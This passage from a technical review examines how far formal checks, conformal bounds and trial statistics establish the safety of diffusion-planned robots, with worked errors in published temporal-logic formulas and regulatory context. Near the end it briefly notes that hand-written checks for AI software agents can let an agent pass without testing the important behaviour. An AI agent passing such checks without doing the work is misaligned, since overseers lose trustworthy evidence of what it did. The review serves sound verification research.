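The proof also depends on a correct map, because the program compares the boxes with the mapped obstacles. The proof applies only at the time steps, which were 0.05 or 0.1 seconds apart. A robot moving at 1 metre per second travels 0.1 metres in the longer interval, so by the rule above the obstacles need an extra margin of about 0.05 metres.

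Nath and colleagues tested the method on a real wheeled robot with two plans from Gemini. The robot stayed inside the boxes both times, but two demonstrations are too few to estimate how often a larger disturbance might occur.

### Conformal bounds on the tracking error

If nobody can establish a disturbance bound, past runs can supply a statistical one. Conformal prediction turns errors on past cases into a bound on the next error, without assuming a particular probability distribution. *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (Natraj, Sinopoli and Kantaros, 2026) applies it to the distance between the motion a simple model predicts and the real system's motion.

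For example, suppose engineers run a robot on 19 randomly chosen planning problems and record its largest deviation in each. The worst of the 19 is 0.3. If the next problem comes from the same source, its deviation is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 20. The chance that it is the largest is therefore 1 in 20, so the robot stays within 0.3 with probability at least 95%. In general, with $n$ past runs and an allowed failure probability $\alpha$, the bound is the value in position

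$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

when the deviations are in increasing order. A bound that holds with 99% probability needs at least 99 runs.

The planner then enlarges every obstacle and shrinks the goal region by this bound. This works with any planner that can handle the tightened problem. For a rule about order, the bound can replace $e$ in the margin rule.

This argument requires exchangeability, which means shuffling the order of the past runs and the new one wouldn't change their joint probability. Independent runs under the same conditions are exchangeable. A worn wheel, a wet floor or harder tasks can break exchangeability. Feedback makes successive time steps within a run depend on each other, so *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (2025) treats each whole run as one data point, with independently drawn starting states and disturbances.

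A planner can break exchangeability by choosing among plans. Suppose the prediction is badly wrong for 5% of candidate plans, and these errors make dangerous plans look safe and short. A planner that picks the best-looking of hundreds of candidates may pick a badly predicted one far more than 5% of the time. Natraj and colleagues avoid this by defining the deviation for each problem as the largest over all control sequences that solve it under the simple model. The bound then holds whichever of these sequences the planner picks. But nobody can execute every sequence, so they approximate the maximum using a finite number of sequences, which weakens the guarantee.

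Their guarantee also applies only to the average over problems. If the robot always succeeds on the easy 90% of problems but only half the time on the hard 10%, its overall success rate is 95%. A user who faces only the hard problems would see about half of the runs fail.

*JEPA-Shield* (Kim, Yuceel and colleagues, 2026) applies conformal bounds to a vehicle that parks using camera images. A neural network predicts the vehicle's motion, and the conformal bound gives a tube around the whole predicted path. The planner improves a sequence of actions by repeatedly adding noise and averaging the better candidates, a procedure that resembles diffusion sampling. It uses the tube to check how much of each sequence the vehicle can follow and still stop safely, and discards the rest. It applies the same check to the final average, because the average of several safe paths can be unsafe.

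For a simulated tractor with a trailer, this shield reduced unsafe runs from 34.4% to zero and raised successful parking from 60.4% to 82.3%. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't automatically cover the plan the planner selects. It also holds only at the ends of short blocks of actions, and only if the vehicle executes the plan without replanning.

### Counting successful runs

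Kim and colleagues observed no violation in 288 trials across three parking tasks. The simplest way to interpret such a result is to treat each trial as a coin toss with an unknown success probability. The Clopper–Pearson method gives an interval for this probability. For $n$ successes in $n$ trials, the lower end of the two-sided 95% interval is

$$0.025^{1/n}.$$

If none of 288 trials violates the formula, the 95% confidence interval for the satisfaction rate extends down to 98.7%, so a violation rate of up to 1.3% remains plausible. With 20 such trials, the lower limit is only 83.2%, as the survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out. Showing a satisfaction rate above 99.9% would take almost 3,700 runs without a violation.

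Comparing two methods also takes many trials. According to the same survey, reliably distinguishing success rates of 60% and 70% requires about 356 independent trials of each method. A slightly tighter statistical method can save a few trials, and *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (2024) applies one to a diffusion policy on a real robot.

All of these calculations require independent trials under the same conditions. *CORE-RL* (2026) meets this requirement by drawing a new starting state and new noise for every run, which is easy in a simulator. On hardware, trials often share a setup, an operator or a battery charge, so their outcomes may be correlated. If so, the true uncertainty is larger than the calculated value.

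### Searching for rare failures

Random trials are a poor way to find rare failures, as the seven collisions in a million simulations show. Diffusion models can also help find these failures, by generating disturbances that make the robot fail. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues, 2024) presents a method called DiFS, which needs a simulator, a probability distribution for the disturbances and a robustness score for the resulting motion.

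DiFS begins with random disturbances, simulates each one and records the robustness. It then trains a diffusion model to generate disturbances that lead to a specified robustness. In the next round, it specifies lower values, simulates the new disturbances and, from all the disturbances simulated so far, keeps those with lower robustness as training data. The rounds continue until a fixed share of the new samples, usually half, are failures. For "not Passageway until Kitchen", the disturbances could be wheel slips, and the robustness could be measured on the robot's actual path.

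One test used a controller for a simulated lunar lander with noisy sensors, which missed its landing pad about once in 1.8 million runs. Collecting about 1,000 failures by random simulation took two billion runs, equivalent to 520 days on one processor core. DiFS used 100,000 runs, in which random simulation would probably have found no failures. Afterwards, 67% of the samples DiFS generated were failures, and 88% of the failures in the random collection had a DiFS failure close to them. A method based on reinforcement learning produced failures 91% of the time but covered only 3% of the collection in this way, because it kept finding nearly the same crash.

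The 67% measures how efficient the search is. Estimating the lander's real failure rate would require weighting each sample by how likely its disturbance is in normal operation. A search that finds no failures doesn't prove the controller is safe, because the model may have missed a type of failure or the simulator may not include it. But each failure it does find gives engineers a specific case to fix.

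Later work makes such searches more flexible. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Wang, Schlichting and colleagues, 2025) trains a model that generates possible failures of an automated car from any initial traffic state at a four-way intersection. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) compresses such models until they are fast enough for the car's planner to use while driving. In simulation, the planner failed much less often and had fewer delays than a standard driving model.

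### LTLDoG on a real robot dog

Feng and colleagues ran 96 trials with a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, in a laboratory and an office. They report that the robot satisfied the rule in 91.67% of laboratory trials and 95.83% of office trials with LTLDoG-S, and in no trials with Diffuser. They don't give the counts behind these percentages, although *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) recommends stating the number of trials as well as the percentage.

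Each method produced six trajectories for each room, 24 in total. If every trajectory had the same number of trials, the robot executed each one four times, which gives 24 trials per method and room. The percentages would then correspond to 22 and 23 successes.

With so few failures, the usual normal approximation breaks down. For 22 successes in 24 trials, it gives a range from 81% to 103%. *VoLo* (2026) recommends the Wilson interval for small samples like this. The table shows it next to the more cautious Clopper–Pearson interval, both at the 95% level:

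| Room and method | Successes | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, LTLDoG-S | 22 of 24 | 74% to 98% | 73% to 99% |
| Office, LTLDoG-S | 23 of 24 | 80% to 99% | 79% to 99.9% |
| Either room, Diffuser | 0 of 24 | 0% to 14% | 0% to 14% |

LTLDoG-S was clearly better than Diffuser, which had no information about the rules. But the intervals are too wide to show that the robot is reliable, and the real uncertainty is probably larger, because the intervals treat all 24 trials as independent.

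The four runs of each trajectory follow the same path and tight corners, so their outcomes may be correlated. If that correlation were 0.5, the 24 trials would carry about as much information as 9.6 independent ones, and the lower end of the Wilson interval for the laboratory success rate would fall from 74% to 61%. The relevant sample size for predicting how well the robot would follow a new trajectory is closer to six, the number of trajectories tested. Even if all six had succeeded in every run, the Clopper–Pearson interval for the success rate on new trajectories would start at 54%.

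Feng and colleagues also selected the trajectories, choosing a generated plan for each formula to run on the real robot based on its feasibility. The trials therefore show how well the robot executes selected plans, not how often the whole system succeeds. In the simulated office, only 66.7% of LTLDoG-S's unselected plans satisfied the rules about visits and their order. If the robot successfully executed 95.83% of satisfying plans and no others, the overall success rate for such rules would be about 64%. In the laboratory, the same calculation gives 88%. These are rough estimates, since the real trials also included avoidance rules and the selection may have removed plans that satisfied the formula but were hard to execute.

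The selection also helps explain why the robot dog did so much better than the simulated robot in the mazes, where the tests included every plan and fewer than 60% of rollouts satisfied rules about order. A hardware test of the whole system would draw 24 new plans at random in each room, execute each once, and count any plan that was too dangerous to execute as a failure.

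## What a satisfied formula says about the safety of a robot

A robot can satisfy its formula and still hurt someone. To conclude that a robot is safe because a formula holds, an engineer needs four premises:

- The formula expresses what people need.
- The labels match the world.
- The formula covers every serious hazard.
- The robot's actual motion satisfies the formula, not just its plan.

Bounds on tracking error can support the last premise, but no proof about a plan or a controller can establish the other three. Roboticists have long known that such guarantees are conditional. *Temporal-Logic-Based Reactive Mission and Motion Planning* (Kress-Gazit, Fainekos and Pappas, 2009) presents a method for generating controllers that are guaranteed to accomplish a task, given a model of the robot and a class of admissible environments. The guarantee no longer applies if the robot meets an environment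 outside that class.

### Formulas with the wrong meaning

LTLDoG's avoidance test shows how easily a formula can go wrong. The robot had to stay out of three separate blocks, L, M and R. With □ for "always", both the preprint and the authors' copy of the accepted journal article print the rule as

$$\Box\,\neg(p_L\wedge p_M\wedge p_R).$$

The formula says that the robot must never be in all three blocks at once. Since the blocks don't overlap, it forbids nothing. The intended rule is $\Box(\neg p_L\wedge\neg p_M\wedge\neg p_R)$, and Feng and colleagues use this form correctly in the PushT task.

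The misplaced negation would also misdirect guidance. Suppose the blocks are discs of radius 0.5 centred at (0,0), (2,0) and (4,0), and a plan goes from (−1,0) to (5,0) in unit steps, through all of them. The intended formula gives this plan a robustness of −0.5. The printed one gives it +1.5, because it uses the distance from each waypoint to the edge of the farthest block. A sampler that followed the printed formula's gradient would push waypoints away from the farthest block, and sometimes into the nearest.

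The mistake probably didn't affect the results, since Diffuser's low satisfaction rate shows that the experiment used a different formula.

Language models make similar mistakes. To find realistic rules for the robot dog, Feng and colleagues asked GPT-4 for about ten formulas over four regions. They told it that the regions were disjoint and that each formula had to be satisfiable. They used simplified versions of the first four. The table shows the other six, where ◇ means "eventually".

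| No. | Formula | Intended rule | What it requires when regions are disjoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $\Diamond(p_0\wedge\Diamond p_1)\to\Diamond p_2$ | visit 2 only after visiting 0 and then 1 | if the robot visits 0 and later 1, it must also visit 2, possibly first |
| 6 | $\Diamond(p_0\wedge p_1)\to\Diamond p_2$ | visit 0 and 1 before 2 | nothing |
| 7 | $\Diamond p_0\vee\Diamond p_1\vee\Diamond p_2\vee\Diamond p_3$ | visit at least three regions | visit at least one region |
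| 8 | $\Diamond(p_0\wedge\Diamond(p_1\wedge\Diamond p_2))\wedge\Box\big(\neg p_3\,\mathsf U\,(p_0\wedge\Diamond(p_1\wedge\Diamond p_2))\big)$ | visit 3 last | something impossible |
| 9 | $\neg p_3\,\mathsf U\,(\Diamond p_0\wedge\Diamond p_1\wedge\Diamond p_2)$ | avoid 3 until after visiting 0, 1 and 2 | visit 0, 1 and 2 at any time |
| 10 | $\neg(p_2\vee p_3)\,\mathsf U\,(p_0\wedge\Diamond p_1)$ | avoid 2 and 3 until after visiting 0 and then 1 | avoid 2 and 3 until reaching 0, then visit 1 at some point |

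Formula 8 fails because "always" includes the last step of the plan. No steps come after it, so the robot would have to be in regions 0, 1 and 2 simultaneously. In formula 9, the part after "until" requires only that the robot visit regions 0, 1 and 2 at some point in the future. If the robot is going to do so, that part is already true at the start, so the ban on region 3 never takes effect.

Feng and colleagues note that the condition in formula 6 can never hold, and that formulas 7, 8 and 9 don't match their descriptions. They miss problems in the other two, formulas 5 and 10. They describe formula 5 as similar to a rule about visiting regions in sequence, but a robot that goes straight to region 2 satisfies it. They describe formula 10 as a combination of two earlier formulas, but it lets the robot enter region 2 between its visits to 0 and 1, which the description forbids.

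A well-formed formula can also miss the purpose of a rule. The laboratory used "not Passageway until Kitchen" because people sit beside the passageway and the robot had to unload in the kitchen before passing them. The formula doesn't mention the load, so a robot that enters Kitchen, keeps its load and then drives past the people satisfies it. "Never be loaded in Passageway", or $\Box\neg(\mathit{Loaded}\wedge\mathit{Passageway})$, would be closer to the purpose, but checking it requires a sensor that detects the load.

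### What automatic checks can find

A program can test a formula before any robot uses it. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), a system that translates ordinary language into temporal logic, checks that each formula is satisfiable (at least one sequence satisfies it) and that at least one sequence violates it. If a formula fails either test, the translation is usually wrong.

LTLDoG's printed formula would pass both tests, because nothing in the logic rules out being in three regions at once. The checker also needs the facts about the map. Let $\delta$ state that at most one region label is true at any step. Then:

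- If $\delta\wedge\neg\varphi$ is unsatisfiable, the formula $\varphi$ forbids nothing on this map.
- If $\delta\wedge\varphi$ is unsatisfiable, no plan can obey it.

The first test catches LTLDoG's printed formula and GPT-4's formula 6, and the second catches formula 8. *Translation of Temporal Logic for Efficient Infinite-State Reactive Synthesis (Full Version)* (2024) describes the same problem in software. In one of its examples, a variable starts at 0 and can only increase, but the specification requires it to eventually fall to −10,000. A check that treats the inequalities as unrelated true-or-false statements misses the contradiction.

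The check must also assume finite sequences. Over infinite time, a robot could satisfy formula 8 by touring regions 0, 1 and 2 forever, so a tool for ordinary LTL would accept the formula even with $\delta$ added. (The robot would also have to stay out of region 3 permanently, although the formula was supposed to make it the last stop.)

Vacuity checks look for parts of a formula that have no effect. The standard example, used in *Vacuity Detection in Temporal Model Checking*, is "every request is eventually followed by a grant". A system that never receives a request satisfies this rule, even if it could never grant one. According to *Bounded Loops* (2026), Beer and colleagues published an efficient way to detect such cases in 2001, and Kupferman and Vardi later gave the general definition, under which a formula holds vacuously if some part of it doesn't affect the outcome.

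When the part occurs only once, a program can test this by replacing it with "true" or "false", whichever makes the formula harder to satisfy. In formula 9, replacing $\neg p_3$ with "false" leaves

$$\mathsf{false}\;\mathsf U\;(\Diamond p_0\wedge\Diamond p_1\wedge\Diamond p_2),$$

which can hold only if the part after "until" is true at the first step. The original formula holds in exactly the same cases, so the ban on region 3 has no effect in any building. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* studies formulas of this kind, which are equivalent to a simpler version of themselves, and shows that detecting them is no more complex than simple checks of a specification's properties.

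Researchers at IBM reported in 1997 that about 20% of specifications typically passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that these passes always pointed to a real problem. *Vacuity in practice*, by Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, cites later studies in which engineers didn't regard every detected vacuity as a problem. For example, a rule about lifts is harmlessly vacuous in a building with one floor. The paper also notes that some definitions of vacuity need slow algorithms.

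Vacuity can also inflate a satisfaction rate. Suppose the rule is "whenever a person steps in front of the robot, it stops within one second". A person steps in front of the robot in four of 100 rollouts, and it fails to stop in time in two of them. The satisfaction rate is 98%, but the robot obeyed the rule in only half of the rollouts that tested it. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (2026) proposes a measure of vacuity for learned policies, to distinguish obeying a rule from never triggering it. Any reported satisfaction rate should at least come with the number of rollouts that triggered the rule.

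None of these checks catches formulas 5, 7 and 10, which are satisfiable, forbid something and have no part that doesn't matter, but express the wrong rule. The same is true of LTLDoG's rule for the office. It requires visiting the door and then the seat, but the caption beside it describes visiting the seat first, and no logical test can determine which order people wanted.

Example plans can reveal such errors. For formula 10, a reviewer could list the sequence "region 0, region 2, region 1" as one the rule should reject. The automaton accepts it, so the formula is wrong. A program can also find useful examples by comparing two candidate formulas. *NeuroNL2LTL* tests whether two formulas are equivalent by checking that no sequence satisfies one and violates the other. If such a sequence exists, the program could show it to the user and ask whether the robot should be allowed to follow it.

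### Labels that don't match the world

Suppose a robot must never come within 1 metre of a person, but its camera misses someone standing against a dark wall. The label "person within 1 metre" is then set to false at every step of a plan that runs straight into her. The checker accepts the plan because the labels it received satisfy the formula.

Even a good detector can miss people often enough to matter. If a robot meets 50 people a day and its detector misses one in 1,000, it will miss someone about every 20 days. A proof that the plan satisfies the formula doesn't protect a person the detector missed.

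Misplaced boundaries are easier to handle than missed people. Suppose the real Passageway is centred at (2, 0.6), but the map puts it at (2,0). Plan B goes through (2,1), which is 0.5 outside the mapped disc but 0.1 inside the real one. If surveyors can show that no boundary is off by more than $e_m$, then

$$\rho(\text{real regions})\;\ge\;\rho(\text{mapped regions})-e_m,$$

so a plan with a margin larger than $e_m$ is safe from this error. No margin helps with a person who isn't on the map at all.

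When a rule contains "until", one wrong label can also lift a ban on a different part of the map. *LTLCodeGen* (Rabiei, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) translates spoken-style instructions into formulas whose basic statements refer to classes of objects on a map, such as chairs. If the rule is "stay out of the passageway until you have reached the refrigerator" and the map labels a filing cabinet as a refrigerator, the formula allows the robot to enter the passageway after it reaches the cabinet.

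One remedy is to record how certain each label is. Wickramarachchi, Francis and Oltramari (2026), in *Embodied Neuro-symbolic AI*, describe a screw-fastening robot whose planner can refuse to act on uncertain facts. Its vision model might identify a screw's thread size with a confidence of 0.70 and its length with a confidence of 0.65. If these scores were accurate and the errors independent, the chance that both facts were right would be only about 46%. But an undetected person has no label, and so no confidence score for the planner to check. A wrong fact can also have a high score. In the same example, the hole's material comes from a design file with a confidence of 1.00, so loading the file for the wrong product would give a wrong torque limit that looks completely reliable.

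Some labels depend on social norms that no sensor can measure. *How to Raise a Robot* (Hemken, Kartmann and colleagues, 2023) describes a care-home robot that has to clear a resident's table without moving private belongings. The table holds dishes, a newspaper and a diary. A conventional symbolic planner obeys the rule exactly, but only after someone has marked each object as personal or not. Hemken and colleagues doubt that anyone could do this for every object and action in a care home.

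Hemken and colleagues also gave the task to ChatGPT 4, which left the diary alone without being told that diaries are private, but this was a single toy example. Existing systems that learn who may access what reach a precision of only about 0.9. Hemken and colleagues write that learning turns "certain enforcement" into "probable observance". The same happens when an exact checker uses a learned label, because the whole system is only as reliable as the label. The researchers recommend learned judgements for everyday norms and symbolic constraints for critical rules.

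### Hazards outside the formula

"Not Passageway until Kitchen" constrains where a robot goes and in what order, but not how hard it pushes if it touches someone. Two identical robots can pass through the same waypoints and get the same result from the verifier even if one moves four times as fast and so has sixteen times the kinetic energy.

STL can express a limit on force if force is one of the signals. But a diffusion planner usually outputs positions and commands, and the force of a collision depends on what the robot hits, so a force limit works better as a check during execution. In Wickramarachchi and colleagues' screw example, the torque must stay below 0.6 newton metres, and the robot stops tightening if the torque rises too steeply, which can mean the screw has gone in crooked.

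Moving people are another hazard. LTLDoG generates a whole trajectory before the robot sets off, which Feng and colleagues name as a limitation. A person walking at 1.5 metres per second can be anywhere within 4.5 metres after three seconds. In the example floor plan, Kitchen's centre is 4 units from the start, so if a unit is a metre, no three-second plan could stay clear of every place the person might be. The problem is manageable if the checker only has to show that the robot can always stop in time. If the robot can detect a person and stop within half a second, it needs to allow for 0.75 metres of walking, plus its own stopping distance. It must repeat this check continuously as it moves.

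### When no plan satisfies every rule

Rules that are reasonable separately can conflict. Suppose a robot has to follow three of them:

- Stay out of Passageway until you have been to Kitchen.
- If the alarm sounds, go to the exit.
- Never enter a burning room.

If Kitchen catches fire before the robot has been there and the exit is beyond Passageway, no plan obeys all three rules. *LTLGuard* (2026), another system for writing temporal-logic requirements, can help to explain such conflicts. When requirements are inconsistent, its checker returns a small subset that is inconsistent by itself, so an engineer knows which rules to reconsider.

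However, this check would find nothing wrong if it were run in advance, because a set of rules is satisfiable if some sequence obeys it, and any sequence without a fire will do. The right test is whether the robot can obey the rules whatever happens in the building, a property called realizability. Kress-Gazit and colleagues' controllers offer this kind of guarantee for an admissible class of environments. If that class excludes kitchen fires, the conflict stays hidden until a fire happens.

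The robot therefore needs a fallback that somebody has chosen in advance. One option is to rank the rules and drop the lowest-ranked one in the conflict. In the fire, the robot would ignore the rule about Passageway and leave. The robot should also record which rule it broke and why, because a program that silently weakens its formula can still report that every plan satisfied the formula, even if some plans satisfied only the weaker version.

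Stopping is the usual last resort, but it isn't always safe. A robot that stops in a passageway during a fire can block the way out. A drone that stops its motors in mid-air will fall, and a robot arm that stops may be left holding something hot above a person. A designer has to check the fallback in every situation where the robot might need it, as carefully as the original plan.

### What the rules for robots require

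Under robot safety standards, manufacturers first identify what could hurt someone, then reduce the risk and show that the protective measures work. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots, and ISO 13482 covers personal care robots. The 2025 revision of ISO 10218 incorporates earlier guidance on contact forces for robots that work alongside people, but a formula about regions doesn't address those forces. For learned components, the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 discusses both AI inside a safety function and conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment.

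The European Union's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and repeals the Machinery Directive on the same day, according to a Northern Ireland Assembly document. (Some older texts give 14 January, which a table from IBF Solutions shows as corrected.) The regulation also covers software, autonomous systems and AI. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* lists examples of AI devices that affect a machine's safety, including anti-collision devices and vision systems that detect people. In a robot with a logical checker, the vision system that supplies the labels may therefore need closer scrutiny than the logic.

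A safety component with AI could originally have fallen under both the Machinery Regulation and the high-risk rules of the EU's AI Act. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, a 2026 amendment called the Digital Omnibus moved machinery to a different section of the AI Act's annex, so most of the act's high-risk requirements no longer apply to it directly. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* quotes the law's reason, which is to avoid overlaps by regulating machinery through its own sector's rules. The Omnibus also amends the Machinery Regulation to better integrate the AI Act's requirements.

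The AI Act's high-risk rules for products now start on 2 August 2028, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline simplification omnibus packages*. The January 2027 date for machinery hasn't moved, according to Intertek's *The EU Omnibus Carve-Out*. Detailed standards for AI in machinery are still missing, but the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises that manufacturers must carry out risk assessments anyway, using current technical standards and considering the state of science. A formula can be evidence that a manufacturer has controlled one of the hazards in such an assessment, but it can't replace the list of hazards.

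### Where a verifier fits in a safety case

Intertek, a certification company, recommends that makers of AI-enabled machinery build a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. Different steps need different evidence. A proof can show that a plan obeys a rule about order, and tests can estimate how often the labels are wrong. A separate protective stop can cover planner failures, for example by cutting power to the wheels when a laser scanner detects something too close.

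Suppose the planner's camera misses one person in 1,000 and the protective stop fails once in every 10,000 times it is needed. If these failures are independent, both happen in one encounter in 10 million. Demonstrating that rate directly, with 95% confidence, would take about 30 million encounters without a failure. Testing each part separately to the same confidence would take about 33,000 trials in total, or more if either part fails during testing.

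Most of this saving depends on the planner and the protective stop failing independently. If they used the same camera, both could miss the same person, and they might fail together as often as once in 10,000 encounters. Fog or a reflective surface might also affect a camera and a laser scanner at the same time. The safety case therefore needs an argument that the failures are independent.

A verifier can check rules about order, such as unloading before passing people or cleaning a tool before touching food, because it keeps track of what has happened. A protective stop can't enforce such rules, since it reacts to what is near the robot and keeps no record of whether the robot has been to Kitchen. When a robot has both, the verifier prevents many dangerous situations and the stop handles those that still arise.

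Many of the newest robots use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements. Wickramarachchi and colleagues write that many systems built on such models offer only limited ways to state and check what a robot must not do. They propose a symbolic planner between perception and control. The learned model could still suggest sequences of actions, but the planner would filter every sequence before the robot executes it. In the screw example, the planner checks the order of five actions, from picking up the screw to verifying the torque, and rejects a sequence that breaks a rule.

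This position paper has a worked example but no experimental results. It appropriately limits its claim, describing plans as checkable "with respect to the abstract model and stated assumptions". The planner can verify that "align" comes before "insert", but this doesn't prove that the learned skill for inserting a screw works.

### Auditability and misplaced trust

Wickramarachchi and colleagues, who work at Bosch, argue that explicit rules make a robot's behaviour auditable. After an accident, an investigator could run the automaton on the recorded positions. If it ends in *failed*, the robot broke its rule, and the investigator can compare the plan with the motion to find out where. If it ends in *done*, the formula or the labels were wrong, or the rule didn't cover the hazard. A network trained only on examples has no comparable rule to check. Explicit rules are also easier to change.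 In the screw example, the system responds to repeated crooked screws by lowering the torque limit from 0.60 to 0.55, after an expert's review.

A passed check can create more confidence than it deserves. *Vacuity Detection in Temporal Model Checking* reports that researchers increasingly see a need to suspect errors even when verification succeeds. *Bounded Loops* makes a related point about the checks that programmers write for AI software agents. Commercial model checkers routinely look for vacuity, but these hand-written checks have no equivalent step, so an agent can pass without being tested on the important behaviour. According to the paper, a pass that "nobody has confirmed is meaningful" is worth very little. A robot's acceptance test can have the same flaw.

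LTLDoG's avoidance rule shows both the benefit and the limits of writing a rule as an explicit formula. Any reader who knows the notation can see that the formula forbids nothing, whereas a mistake inside a learned reward would be much harder to spot. But the formula appears unchanged in the preprint and the accepted version, so neither authors nor reviewers corrected it. The experiment also evidently tested a different rule, so an audit of the printed formula would not have covered the rule that was tested.

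The case for auditability is stronger overall, provided that people audit the formula the robot actually uses. The program could generate the documentation from that formula and publish it with the labelling function and a few example plans that the rule should accept or reject. For the three blocks, one plan that drives through block L would have revealed the error.
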